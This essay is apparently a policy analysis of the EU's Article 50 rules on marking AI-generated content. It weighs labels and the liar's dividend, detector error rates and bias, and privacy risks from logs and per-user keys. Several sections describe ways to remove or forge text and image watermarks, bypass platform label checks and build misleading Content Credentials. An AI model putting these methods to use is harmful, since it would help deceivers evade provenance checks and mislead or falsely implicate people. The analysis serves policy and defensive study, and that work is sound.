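One possible remedy is to label real content as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an earlier study of fact-checks in which a "verified" label on checked headlines counteracted the extra trust in unchecked ones. Camera signatures could do the same for photographs, though few carry one yet.

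### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, real evidence becomes easier to dismiss. This advantage to dishonest people is called the liar's dividend. In January 2021, for example, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake.

Clark and Lewandowsky put a false deepfake warning on a real video. In the 2023 experiment, 90% of viewers judged the official guilty on the basis of the video when it had no warning, compared with 66% when it did. In the 2024 experiment, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and the difference in guilt ratings was not statistically significant. So a false warning can discredit real footage, but by how much is uncertain. The experiments also only approximate a politician's denial of a real recording, because the warning seemed to come from the platform. Viewers may believe a politician's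 denial less because the politician has an obvious motive to lie.

General warnings seem to be a bigger risk. In 2023, Clark and Lewandowsky reminded some viewers only that deepfakes exist. The reminder made them less sure that the official was guilty, but no more likely to think that the real video was fake. In an earlier experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, while nearly half also marked at least one real video as fake. The labels that Article 50 requires are safer because they apply to a particular item.

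Marking could reduce the liar's dividend by making some denials checkable. If the candidate claims that a genuine recording of him came from a particular company's generator, a journalist can upload it to that company's detector. Finding no mark would weaken his claim, though it wouldn't prove that the recording is real. It would weaken the claim further if nearly all generators marked their output durably.

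Marking could also make matters worse, because a liar could cite a mark on real footage as evidence that it is fake. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. One of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups worried that wrong labels on historic photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust. Most participants in their survey thought that users who learned of such errors would lose trust in the labels.

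No one has measured which of these effects is stronger. None of the studies above ran the experiment this would require, in which someone denies a real recording and researchers compare viewers who have access to working detectors with viewers who don't.

### What marks can do without convincing readers

Supporters of marking can accept nearly all of these findings and still defend the policy. Their best argument is that marks also serve people other than the person scrolling through a feed, who may not be their most important user. A platform can use marks to find copies of a fake, show them to fewer people or remove them. A journalist can use a mark to establish where a clip came from before reporting on it, and a researcher can use marks to count how much AI content circulates before an election. These uses don't depend on whether a small label changes a voter's mind. Wittenberg and colleagues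 suggest combining labels with demotion, removal and penalties for accounts that break the rules.

The reply is sound within limits, but the evidence for it so far shows only what marks could achieve. Indicator's two audits found that platforms can read marks but often fail to. Neither audit examined whether fewer people saw or believed a fake because a platform had detected its mark. The companies have only recently begun to let journalists and researchers use their text detectors, so there has been little time for results.

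Supporters can also argue that small effects add up. If 28 more people in every 1,000 reject a false claim, that makes 28,000 more in an audience of a million. But the number of people who wrongly doubt a true claim also grows with the audience, so audience size alone doesn't determine whether labels help.

Another argument for labels is that people have a right to know what they are looking at, however they use the information. The public seems to agree. Of the 897 participants who had seen labels in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% didn't. Gallegos and colleagues also note that labels can help people choose what to read, even if they don't make the content less persuasive. This is a good reason to tell people when content is AI-generated, but it doesn't show that they will judge that content more accurately.

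The most useful evidence would come from a platform that used marks to find harmful fakes, demoted some of them and compared their spread with that of similar fakes it left alone. Only the platforms can easily run that test, and Article 50 doesn't require them to run it or publish the result.

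## Removing, forging and misreading marks

In the experiments on labels, the researchers knew which pictures AI had made. A journalist or a platform has to rely on the mark, which can fail in four ways:

- It gets lost, because someone removes it or because people edit and copy the content.
- Someone puts it on content that the provider's system didn't make.
- The content never had one.
- The mark is correct, but people take it as proof of something it doesn't show.

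Each failure needs its own remedy. For instance, a more durable watermark is harder to remove, but it does not help with a picture from a model that never applied one.

### Why no watermark is impossible to remove

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the content. The proof concerns "strong" watermarks, which would have to withstand every attack by an attacker with limited computing power. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words.

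Suppose a student has a watermarked essay from a chatbot. The student doesn't need the same essay in different words, only another essay that would get the same grade. The theorem assumes that the student can do two things:

- judge whether a changed essay is still as good as the original, which is usually easier than writing one
- make small random changes that often enough preserve the quality, and that together can lead fairly quickly from one good essay to almost any other.

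If the student keeps only the changes that don't make the essay worse, the text eventually becomes a roughly random pick from all the good essays on the topic. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of those, since otherwise it would flag many essays that people wrote themselves. It will therefore almost certainly not flag the final essay, even though the student never learned the secret key or which watermark the company used.

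Zhang and colleagues also tried this attack on three text watermarks used with a small Llama model. Average detection scores, initially 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above chance, fell to between 0.7 and 1.6, below a common threshold of about 1.6. GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, but this comparison covers only texts on which the attack worked.

Ordinary watermarks can still be useful, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues list uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data, making cheating and misinformation more laborious, and tracing exact copies. Compliance with Article 50 also remains possible, because the article requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

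*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the assumptions hold in practice on three text watermarks, not including SynthID-Text. After 100 to 1,000 rounds of changes, language models could still tell which of two starting texts each result came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but they removed it while preserving quality, as judged by people, only about 10% of the time.

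A text can lose its watermark long before it becomes unrecognisable, so the perfect score in the tracing test is less reassuring than it looks. The 10% figure is the better measure, but it depends on judges built from models that are now old. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) expected progress in AI to help attackers, because better models judge and rewrite text better but don't make watermarks easier to embed.

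The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't use an unmarked model as good as the marked one. Many real attackers can, and they can generate a new essay instead of removing the mark.

### How much editing a text watermark survives

Most people who weaken a text watermark aren't attacking it. They are just editing. SynthID-Text calculates the values for each token from the four tokens before it, so replacing one token disturbs up to five places in the text. *Watermarking*, the 2026 paper on auditing compliance, works out the effect for an editor who replaces tokens at random. If the share replaced is *d*, the share of the signal that remains is (1 − *d*)⁵. The detector can't tell which places are still intact, so the length of text it needs grows with the square of the loss:

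| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Text needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 59% | about 3× |
| 25% | 24% | about 18× |
| 40% | 8% | about 165× |

Real editors tend to rework some sentences and leave others alone, which damages a watermark less than changes scattered evenly through the text. Still, Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's watermark also fell steeply, to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. Translation does more damage, and Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which text watermarks didn't survive it.

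*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) is therefore roughly right about anyone willing to have another model rewrite the whole text, but removal is much harder for someone who wants to keep the original wording.

### Did the removal tools of August 2026 work?

Nobody has shown that the tools for removing Anthropic's watermark worked. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the best-known tool in about five hours. The tool didn't guarantee that a watermark was gone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*.

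SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) explains that such tools often only strip metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark consists of neither, so stripping them leaves it untouched. To weaken it, a tool has to rewrite much of the text, and SC Media reported on 13 August that Meyer acknowledged his tool's rewriting didn't work yet. Six days later, Stanciuc described the tool as rewriting text as well. It may have improved in between, but without access to Anthropic's detector, neither Meyer nor his users could check whether the rewriting weakened the watermark.

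SC Media also saw a security risk in the rush to install unverified software. A worried user could easily install an unknown program that makes the prose clumsier and fails to remove the watermark.

### Images: ordinary handling and deliberate attacks

Visible marks on images and videos are the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Sora 2 puts a small logo on its videos. 404 Media tested three websites that remove the logo, and *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that all three did so seamlessly.

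Invisible watermarks hold up well if nobody attacks them. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark to 500 AI images, then compressed the images, cropped them by 10% or imitated a screenshot shared on social media. The detector still found the watermark in every image after each change. Pixel Seal is the strongest image watermark in Meta's collection, so others may do worse.

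Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a program that removes image watermarks without knowing which kind a picture contains, or whether it contains one. According to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a watermark has to be both invisible and resistant to cropping and shrinking, which leaves designers few places to hide it. The title goes too far, because a successful attack shows only that a watermark is no defence against people who try to remove it, and most people who post AI pictures probably don't try.

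In practice, a deceiver may not need to alter the watermark. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes a test in which reporters at China's Southern Metropolis Daily posted AI pictures of handmade jewellery on several social platforms. Every platform labelled the originals within ten minutes. After the reporters ran the same pictures through tools that mostly sell for 1 to 10 yuan, the labels no longer appeared, even on a picture with the words "AI-generated" printed on it. The invented shop soon attracted followers, and someone asked how to buy the earrings.

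An engineer told the reporters that the tools are a primitive form of attack and leave real watermarks in the pixels intact. Experts told the newspaper that platforms mostly screen the metadata, because checking the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow. A more robust watermark would make no difference on these platforms until they started checking for it.

### Forged marks

Souverain describes forgery as the reverse of removal. A plagiarist removes the mark from the model's text, while a forger copies the mark onto text the model didn't generate, perhaps to discredit the company behind the model with fraudulent or antisemitic content. Pang (2024) found in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* that common design choices made text watermarks surprisingly easy to remove or forge. Pang studied watermarks that shift a model's probabilities, so the results don't directly show how vulnerable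 SynthID-Text is.

A false mark on a genuine photograph can do more harm than a missing mark on a fake. Suppose that one in ten pictures of a protest is AI-generated, and that a detector recognises 90% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the real ones. A viewer who trusts the detector and doesn't think of tampering should conclude the following:

| Result of the check | Chance that the picture is real |
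|---|---|
| Not checked | 90% |
| No mark found | about 99% |
| Mark found | about 1% |

Removing the mark from a fake raises its credibility from 90% to 99%, while forging a mark on a real photograph lowers its credibility from 90% to 1%. A forged mark does more damage the more accurate people believe the detector to be, and a photographer without a signed original has little evidence that the photograph is real.

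Removing marks is probably much more common than forging them, since removal helps anyone passing off an AI picture as real, whereas forgery mainly helps people who want to discredit true evidence or frame a company. But those people include governments and others with plenty of resources.

Some people who want to discredit a real photograph may not have to forge a mark, because an AI tool may add a genuine one after a trivial change. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* warns that such a credential doesn't show who authored the content, but a hostile official can leave that out when announcing that "the detector found an AI mark".

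### When two marks contradict each other

Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image's signed metadata and its watermark can contradict each other, although each is meant to serve as a backup if the other is lost. They gave each of their 500 watermarked AI images a Content Credential stating only that someone had edited the picture in a photo editor. The signature and the watermark both passed their separate checks.

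The researchers did this by leaving out the statement that AI had made the picture, which they say the standard doesn't require a signer to include. They broke no encryption. When they uploaded one of the images to the public website for checking Content Credentials, the site showed it as edited by a human and didn't mention AI. The only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate, and a commercial one would have avoided it.

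The credential omitted AI's involvement without containing a denial of it, but few viewers would notice the omission, and a valid signature makes the picture seem more trustworthy than it is. Ziv (2026) worries in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* about this kind of false confidence in content marked as genuine. It could also arise without any intent to deceive, if someone retouches an AI picture in software that signs the edit without checking for a watermark.

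Comparing the two marks is a simple remedy in principle. Nemecek and colleagues wrote a program that reports a conflict when a valid credential doesn't mention AI but the watermark identifies the image as AI-generated. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the compressed, cropped and screenshot versions. However, they controlled both the signing and the detection, and used only one watermark. A real checking service would first have to query the right company's detector, which may be difficult until providers make their detectors work together. If an attacker also removes the watermark, only the misleading credential remains, so there is nothing to compare.

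Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that editing software should have to check a picture for watermarks before signing it. This would prevent honest mistakes, but the software's makers would need access to other companies' detectors.

### Content that never had a mark

Nemecek and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL, an image model that anyone can download, for their experiment. They switched off its built-in watermark so that it wouldn't interfere with theirs. They could do this because people who run an open-weight model on their own computer control the software around it. Other people can do the same to produce unmarked pictures without having to attack a watermark.

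Article 50 has little effect on much of this content because it puts no duty on private users or on developers who publish only a model, and is hard to enforce against small foreign apps. Even compliant companies can leave chatbot comments of fewer than 200 tokens unmarked.

Logging can't fill this gap, because a provider has no record of what people generate at home. Souverain recommends more research on building text watermarks into the models themselves. In one approach, a model learns to imitate the output of a watermarked one. In another, the developer slightly shifts some of the model's internal numbers at random and keeps the shifts as a secret key. Such marks might survive when others compress or retrain the model, so they could reach many people who never think about marking. But they can't be added to copies of older models that people have already downloaded, and a user who wants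 to avoid marks can keep using those.

A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made the content. It is weakest for serious deceptions, because the people who plan them have the strongest reason to choose a model that doesn't mark its output.

### A thousand essays

A teacher can be misled even if nobody tampers with a mark. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, about four in five flags were correct. The same detector catches 39% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, but if only 20 students used AI, its flags are much less trustworthy:

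| | 100 essays AI-written | 20 essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays caught | 39 | about 8 |
| AI essays missed | 61 | about 12 |
| Honest writers flagged | about 9 | about 10 |
| Flags that are wrong | about 1 in 5 | more than half |

The detector works equally well in both classes, but in the class where fewer students cheat, a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

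These rates come from the Case Western test of Google's open-source code, not from Gemini's or Claude's detector. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent students but catch fewer AI essays. The example also assumes that the watermarked model wrote every AI essay, which makes the detector look more effective than it would be in practice.

Even at a low rate, false alarms also add up over time. If each honest essay has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a student who hands in 20 has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

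Detectors that judge style can also mistake human writing for AI output, and the problem is usually worse than with watermarks. Even Goedecke, who thinks text watermarks are easy to remove, points out that a person is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce its watermark.

### When the mark is right and the accusation is wrong

A student who wrote an essay alone and then had a chatbot improve the wording could be falsely accused even if the detector made no mistake, as could the press officer whose statement Claude translated. Stanciuc reports Meyer's objection that Claude's watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* likewise predicts that many readers will take a mark as a sign that AI wrote the whole text, when it may have written only a small part.

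*Watermarks Without Verification*, by Nemecek and colleagues, explains that a detector's false-positive rate applies to text without any watermark. Text that a person drafted and a model edited falls between marked and unmarked text, and researchers have published few error rates for it. A school that allows AI for proofreading but not for writing would need a detector that can distinguish these uses, and a single score for the whole text can't do that reliably.

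Watermark detection also burdens some writers more than others. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which native and non-native English speakers used AI under the same rules, which allowed only grammar help. The non-native speakers' essays carried stronger watermark signals because the AI changed more of their words. Nemecek and colleagues count the resulting flags as false positives. The detector was right that AI chose those words, but the students had followed the rules and were still more likely to face an accusation.

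The language of a text can also affect detection. Many models split Chinese or Arabic into more tokens than English text with the same content, which changes the statistics the detector relies on. This could make detection easier or harder, so the effect has to be measured for each language, but the standard tests rarely do this. Nemecek and colleagues examined seven of the main benchmarks for text, image, video and audio watermarks, and only one reported results by language or group.

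That audio benchmark covered 25 languages. After certain alterations, detectors falsely reported a mark more often in women's speech than in men's, and error rates for Georgian and Esperanto were unusual. For images, Nemecek and colleagues found no published test of whether detection varies with the people or cultures shown, so their concern there is plausible but unproven.

One proposal is for providers to report false alarms and missed marks separately for each language and group, which seems a minimum for an EU-wide law. Equalising the error rates is harder. Using a separate detection threshold for non-native speakers would require identifying them, and many people would reasonably refuse to disclose whether they are native speakers.

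### A detector that can answer "inconclusive"

*Watermarking* proposes to make such limits part of compliance. Before releasing a system, the provider would publish a certificate showing how well its detector works for each language, subject, text length and amount of editing, including the cases where it fails. The detector would issue a signed report for every text it checks, with the result "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". After release, the provider would monitor the error rates and recalibrate the detector when the model changed.

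The detector compares a text's score with those of similar texts whose origin the provider knows. It rules out "unmarked" only if very few unmarked texts scored as high, and "marked" only if few marked texts scored as low. If it can rule out neither, or both, the result is inconclusive. The provider can set a separate limit for each error. The paper allows 1% for wrongly attributing a text to the model and 10% for wrongly classifying a marked text as unmarked, arguing that a false attribution has worse consequences.

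In a simulation with a simplified watermark, the error rates stayed close to these limits, but keeping them there left many results inconclusive. At 200 tokens, with 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed only 24% of the marked texts and was inconclusive on two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 90%. A text that meets the Code's 200-token minimum for watermarking may therefore still be too short for reliable detection.

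The proposal would clearly improve on a bare yes or no, but it depends on choosing the right comparison texts, and a teacher doesn't know how much a student has edited a chatbot's answer. When the simulated detector used unedited texts for comparison but checked texts with 15% of their tokens replaced, it wrongly cleared between 80% and nearly 100% of the marked texts. The simulation also left out paraphrasing and translation, which damage a watermark more than random replacements do.

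Even with a 1% limit on false positives, most of the essays a detector flags could be human-written if few students used AI. If 20 of 1,000 essays were AI-written and lightly edited, the detector would correctly flag about five of them and could wrongly flag nearly ten others. The paper acknowledges this and says that no report should present a score as the probability that AI wrote a text. It also points out an awkward incentive in the Code. Providers may restrict access to unreliable text detectors, so a company that improves its detector may lose the right to keep it from the public.

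### Careless people and determined ones

Despite these results, a marking rule can be useful without stopping the most determined deceivers, just as a bicycle lock is useful without stopping professional thieves. Edelman and colleagues, whose theorem is the strongest argument against watermarks, ask regulators to have realistic expectations rather than to end marking.

How good this reply is depends on who causes the harm:

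| Who | Examples | What a mark can do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless people | Sharing an AI picture in the belief that it is real; training a model on AI text by accident | Quite a lot, if someone checks for it |
| People who would like to hide AI use but won't work hard at it | A student with a deadline; a seller with invented products | Deter some of them, until removal becomes cheap and easy |
| Determined people | Bank fraud with a cloned voice; an organised smear campaign; discrediting real evidence | Little, unless they make a mistake |

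Marks probably work best against careless people, who may well be the largest group. But the harms that politicians and researchers cite to justify marking come mostly from people with a strong motive. Andre Kassis, who led the University of Waterloo study, mentions political smear campaigns and non-consensual pornography in the university's announcement. A mark on a pornographic image may help investigators find out which tool someone used, but such images hurt the person shown even if everyone knows they are fake.

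Nobody has measured how much of the total harm each of these groups causes, so the share that marking could prevent is unknown. The campaign consultant has a client, a reputation and a possible fine to consider, so she will probably leave the marks on her hospital clip. Someone posting anonymously who wants to spread the same clip without marks can generate it with a model that doesn't add them.

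## Whether marks can track users: printer dots, China's rules and the EU design

Some of the people who leave marks in place have good reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose a nurse learns of an unannounced plan to close her hospital. She writes an anonymous post about it and asks a chatbot to improve the wording, so the post carries a watermark. How much the watermark helps her employer find her depends on what it reveals, who can read it and which records someone can compare it with.

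### Yellow dots on paper

The closest precedent is the pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre wide, that some colour laser printers add to every page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, collected test pages from supporters, compared the dots and worked out the code for one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots form a 15 by 8 grid, according to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, and anyone with a blue light or a magnifying glass can see them.

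A serial number identifies only the printer, so an investigator still has to find out who owned it, perhaps from a sales record, and who was using it at the minute the page was printed. In an office, a log of print jobs might quickly show who the user was.

The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted that the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read them, but EFF published a program that decodes them, so anyone who obtained a page from one of these printers could learn which machine had produced it. EFF also objected that no law kept the government from misusing the information, and that underground democracy movements, like the one behind Russian samizdat in the 1980s, need anonymous paper documents.

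It is still unclear how many printers do this. In a warning added in 2015, EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* mentions government documents suggesting that all major manufacturers had secretly agreed to make their printouts traceable. EFF didn't know whether this was correct, but it advises people to assume that every recent colour laser printer adds some kind of code, even if they can't see any dots.

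According to EFF, Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether the dots were legal in Europe. Frattini (2008) replied in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* that the Commission knew of no specific law on them and that the information was not necessarily personal data. He added that if individuals could be identified from their printouts, this might violate their rights to privacy and data protection. The same reasoning applies to AI marks, because a number in a mark can identify a user to anyone who holds the list matching numbers to users, even if it means nothing to others.

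### China's content numbers

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require more than Article 50 does. Under their Article 5, AI services must write the type of content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content into a file's metadata. A separate technical document sets out the provider codes, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

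Article 6 requires platforms to check this metadata. They must add a visible notice and write their own name or code, and another reference number, into the file if the metadata shows that AI generated the content, if the user declares that it did, or if they suspect it themselves. The metadata in a file found online can therefore identify both the company that generated the content and the one that last distributed it.

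The record omits platforms before the last one because of cost, according to Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at China's internet regulator. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, he writes that recording every platform would make content easier to trace but would cost more to transmit, store and process. He doesn't mention user privacy as a reason.

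None of the required items names the user, and an outsider can't identify the user from the reference number alone. But if the provider records which account received each number, it can use the number to find the account without searching through any content.

The Measures require a provider to keep logs only when it supplies content without a visible label. Article 9 allows this if the user asks for it and the user agreement spells out the user's responsibilities, but the provider must then keep the "relevant logs" for at least six months. The article doesn't specify what they contain, but a log would be of little use for holding a user responsible unless it identified them. So the rule singles out people who want to publish without a visible label, including both fraudsters and people with an honest reason to avoid attention.

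Article 10 of China's labelling rules forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or concealing the labels, and Article 13 lists public security departments among the authorities that deal with violations. A dissident who strips the metadata from a satirical picture to protect herself may have trouble convincing them that she did not act maliciously.

Fábrega and colleagues note that a Californian law, S 942, lists the specific information the metadata must contain, as China's rules do. Democracies can therefore require detailed metadata too, and the danger to users depends largely on who can make a company match that metadata to an account.

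### What the EU asks the mark to show

Article 50 requires a mark to show only that content is artificial. In point 94 of its Guidelines, the European Commission writes that the duty focuses on the content's artificial origin, "not on who created the content". It adds that information about the creator "should not be processed" when providers mark content or check it for marks, and that providers should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is complete.

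The Guidelines aren't binding, but the EU data protection law they rest on is. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a given purpose and to protect privacy by default. A provider that put account numbers into its watermarks would have to explain why it needed them to show that a text was AI-generated, and it is hard to see how it could.

| | Printer dots | China's metadata | EU marks |
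|---|---|---|---|
| What the mark reveals | Serial number, date and time | Provider, content number, last platform | That AI made or changed the content; in files, usually also who signed it and when |
| Who can read it | At first the Secret Service; later anyone, for the decoded printers | Platforms, and probably anyone who inspects the file | Anyone, for signed metadata; the provider and organisations it approves, for most text watermarks |
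| Records behind it | Sales records and print logs, where they exist | Records of the provider and the platform, including logs in some cases | None that Article 50 requires, but often ordinary account records |

The EU mark reveals the least, but for images the difference is smaller than the legal texts suggest, because signed metadata usually records the time. If a provider generates and keeps ten million images a day, a time stamp accurate to the second narrows the search to about 116 of them. Anyone comparing those with the picture would soon find the right one, so the time identifies an image nearly as well as a Chinese content number.

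Point 94 also covers only what a provider does for marking and detection, not the records it keeps for other purposes, such as billing, security or letting users reread old conversations.

### From the mark to an account

A watermark that contains no information about users can still help someone find the nurse. It would take these steps:

1. The police submit her post to the detectors of several AI companies.
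2. One detector finds its company's mark.
3. The police obtain a legal order for the account that generated the text.
4. The company searches its saved conversations, if it still has them.

For example, the police can apply to use Anthropic's text detector. These steps would work even if, as the company says, its mark identifies no one, because the user's name comes from the account.

The mark itself links an anonymous post to one company. With only ten likely providers, the police could in principle send orders to all ten without any mark, so the mark saves them nine searches. It may matter more in law, because authorities usually need a reason to demand data from a particular company, and a detector's result gives them one.

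Account records are the greater danger for most people. The blogger andreisavine argues in *AI watermarking is not the real trap* that providers' logs could connect content to users before any company added a watermark. The blogger predicts that employers, rights holders and people bringing lawsuits will use these records before intelligence agencies do. This is a forecast, but the part about employers is easy to believe. If the nurse used a chatbot through the hospital's subscription, an administrator may be able to read the conversation without a detector or a court order.

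### Account numbers and secret keys

A multi-bit watermark could carry the account number itself, which would make the account log unnecessary. Twenty bits (zeros or ones) can number a million accounts, and 33 can number everyone on Earth. Nemecek and colleagues explain that in text, the message (here, the account number) can determine which secret key the program uses, or how it divides the vocabulary into favoured and other words. A longer message needs a longer text because each word choice can carry only a little information.

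A provider could also track customers with an ordinary zero-bit watermark by giving each of them a different key. The text would contain no identifying number, but the provider could find out who generated it by trying each customer's key until one matched.

Trying many keys produces many false matches, however. With a false-positive rate of 1% for each key, a million wrong keys would give about 10,000 matches by chance. The provider can keep the overall risk of a false match at 1% by setting a stricter threshold for each key, but it then needs more text. The following lengths are for an idealised text in which the model always chooses between two equally likely words and the watermark uses a single tournament round:

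| Keys the provider tries | Chance of a false match allowed per key | Length at which the right key has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 90 tokens |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 150 tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | about 290 tokens |
| 1 million | 0.000001% | about 500 tokens |

Real text gives the model less choice, so all of these lengths would be greater, but their proportions would stay roughly the same. Picking one customer out of a million takes about six times as much text as detecting an ordinary mark, while picking one out of ten takes less than twice as much. Individual keys would therefore work best in the kind of investigation the nurse has to fear, where an employer already has a short list of suspects.

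As Nemecek and colleagues argued about Claude, no outside test can rule out such a scheme. Each key makes the model more likely to choose words that it might have chosen anyway. Without the keys, a text with a mark specific to one customer looks the same as a text with a mark used for all customers.

Two customers might still catch a careless provider by each sending the same prompt thousands of times and counting how often each word appears in the responses. With a shared key, the same words should be favoured in both sets of responses, so a lasting difference between the accounts would be suspicious. But the provider might have an innocent reason, such as replacing its keys regularly for security. And finding that two accounts share a key wouldn't show that a third does too, because a provider could reserve special keys for a handful of people whom a government had asked about.

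An independent auditor would have to find out how many keys there are, how the company assigns and replaces them, and who holds them. Nemecek and colleagues point out that auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields, but none has access here. One visit would not be enough, because a company could change its keys the following week. Regular audits, some at short notice, would make Anthropic's assurance and similar ones much more credible.

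### What a log has to store

Searching a store of past outputs can identify AI content even after the watermark is gone. When drafting the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues treated logs and fingerprints as a fallback where neither metadata nor watermarks are reliable, for example in text. Nemecek and colleagues cite researchers who recommend such searches as a defence against paraphrasing.

The price is that the provider has to store something about what every user produced, although most of them deceive nobody. How much it stores makes a great difference:

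| What the provider keeps | What it can recognise | What a data leak or legal order could expose |
|---|---|---|
| An exact digest of each output | Unchanged copies | Whether the system produced a text that someone already has |
| A fingerprint that small edits barely change | Lightly edited copies | The same, and perhaps hints about the content |
| The full output | Some paraphrases as well | Everything the system wrote |
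| The full output and the account | No more than the full output alone | Who asked for what |

Linking outputs to accounts does not help recognise AI content, because a provider can check whether its system wrote a text without knowing for whom. The data protection rule against collecting more data than necessary should therefore exclude such linking, at least if marking is the only justification.

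However, removing the account from a log doesn't make it anonymous. A letter of complaint usually contains the sender's name, and the nurse's post may mention a meeting that only three people attended. The log could also implicate the wrong person, since a short thank-you note might match the conversations of thousands of users.

Storing only a digest of each text is the safest option, but it is nearly useless for prose because changing a single comma produces a different digest. To recognise rewritten text, a provider has to keep the text itself or something close to it. Data protection law can limit who sees these records and how long the provider keeps them, but it can't remove the conflict between privacy and detection.

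China's main AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months, according to Yu's article in Geopolitechs. A similarly complete log in Europe would contain much of what people ask AI to write, including job applications and letters to doctors.

The final Code makes logging optional, which seems right. Mandatory logging would reduce everyone's privacy, and someone determined to deceive could still use a model that keeps no log. But the EU has given up its best chance of recognising AI-generated text after a thorough rewrite.

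### What providers learn when people check

Suppose the nurse's post reaches a journalist, who wants to know whether AI wrote it. To check for a text watermark, the journalist has to send the post to the provider. The provider then knows which story the journalist is working on and may see a confidential document before publication. The Code requires the provider to delete the upload, but neither the journalist nor the source can confirm that it has.

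Checking a file's Content Credentials can leave a similar trace. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a warning from WITNESS that some validators contact an outside server. The server can then record who checked which picture, from where and when. According to WITNESS, C2PA's specifications require neither consent nor an opt-out for this. Signing a file can also create such records, for instance when the software requests a time stamp.

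The restriction of text detectors to verified experts makes this problem slightly worse, because the provider must know who the experts are and can connect each check with a named organisation. It also recalls the early days of the printer dots. The police can apply to check a text for Claude's mark, but the nurse can't find out whether her own post carries one. (Journalists and researchers can apply as well, so the police don't have the monopoly that Xerox described for the Secret Service.)

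Detectors that run on the user's own device, which the European Commission prefers, would prevent most of these traces. They are fairly easy to build for signed metadata, since checking a signature requires no secret, but harder for most watermarks, because anyone who extracted the secret key from the detector could forge marks.

Publicly detectable watermarks are a possible way out. Nemecek and colleagues describe schemes in which anyone can check for the mark with a public key but can't use that key to forge it. The nurse and the journalist could then check the post offline. Such a scheme would also help with the suspicion about individual keys, because outsiders could confirm that everyone's text matched the same published key. (They still couldn't rule out a second, secret mark.)

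But public detection protects the people who check content better than the people who wrote it, because the nurse's employer can check for the mark too. Someone with a detector at home can also keep editing a text until the mark no longer shows.

### Names in Content Credentials

Critics' argument that marks can track users is strongest for Content Credentials, which can hold names as well as technical details. WITNESS makes this argument in its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. About thirty experts reviewed the report's seven scenarios, according to WITNESS's summary *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). The summary lists journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among the most exposed.

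In one scenario, a filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to the credentials of every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in a menu she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad without giving her name, but the file's credentials include it.

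The filmmaker used no AI, so Article 50 wouldn't have required her software to add anything. Techdirt still sees a danger in marking mandates, because they turn a voluntary industry standard into something that software everywhere supports. That is a fair concern about an indirect effect, but it would be misleading as a description of EU law, because the Code doesn't require names. A default setting that publishes someone's name without her knowledge would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement of data protection by default.

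In a passage that IPTC quotes, the Code encourages providers to store any sensitive information in the metadata separately from the AI mark. That should make it easier to remove a name without removing the mark.

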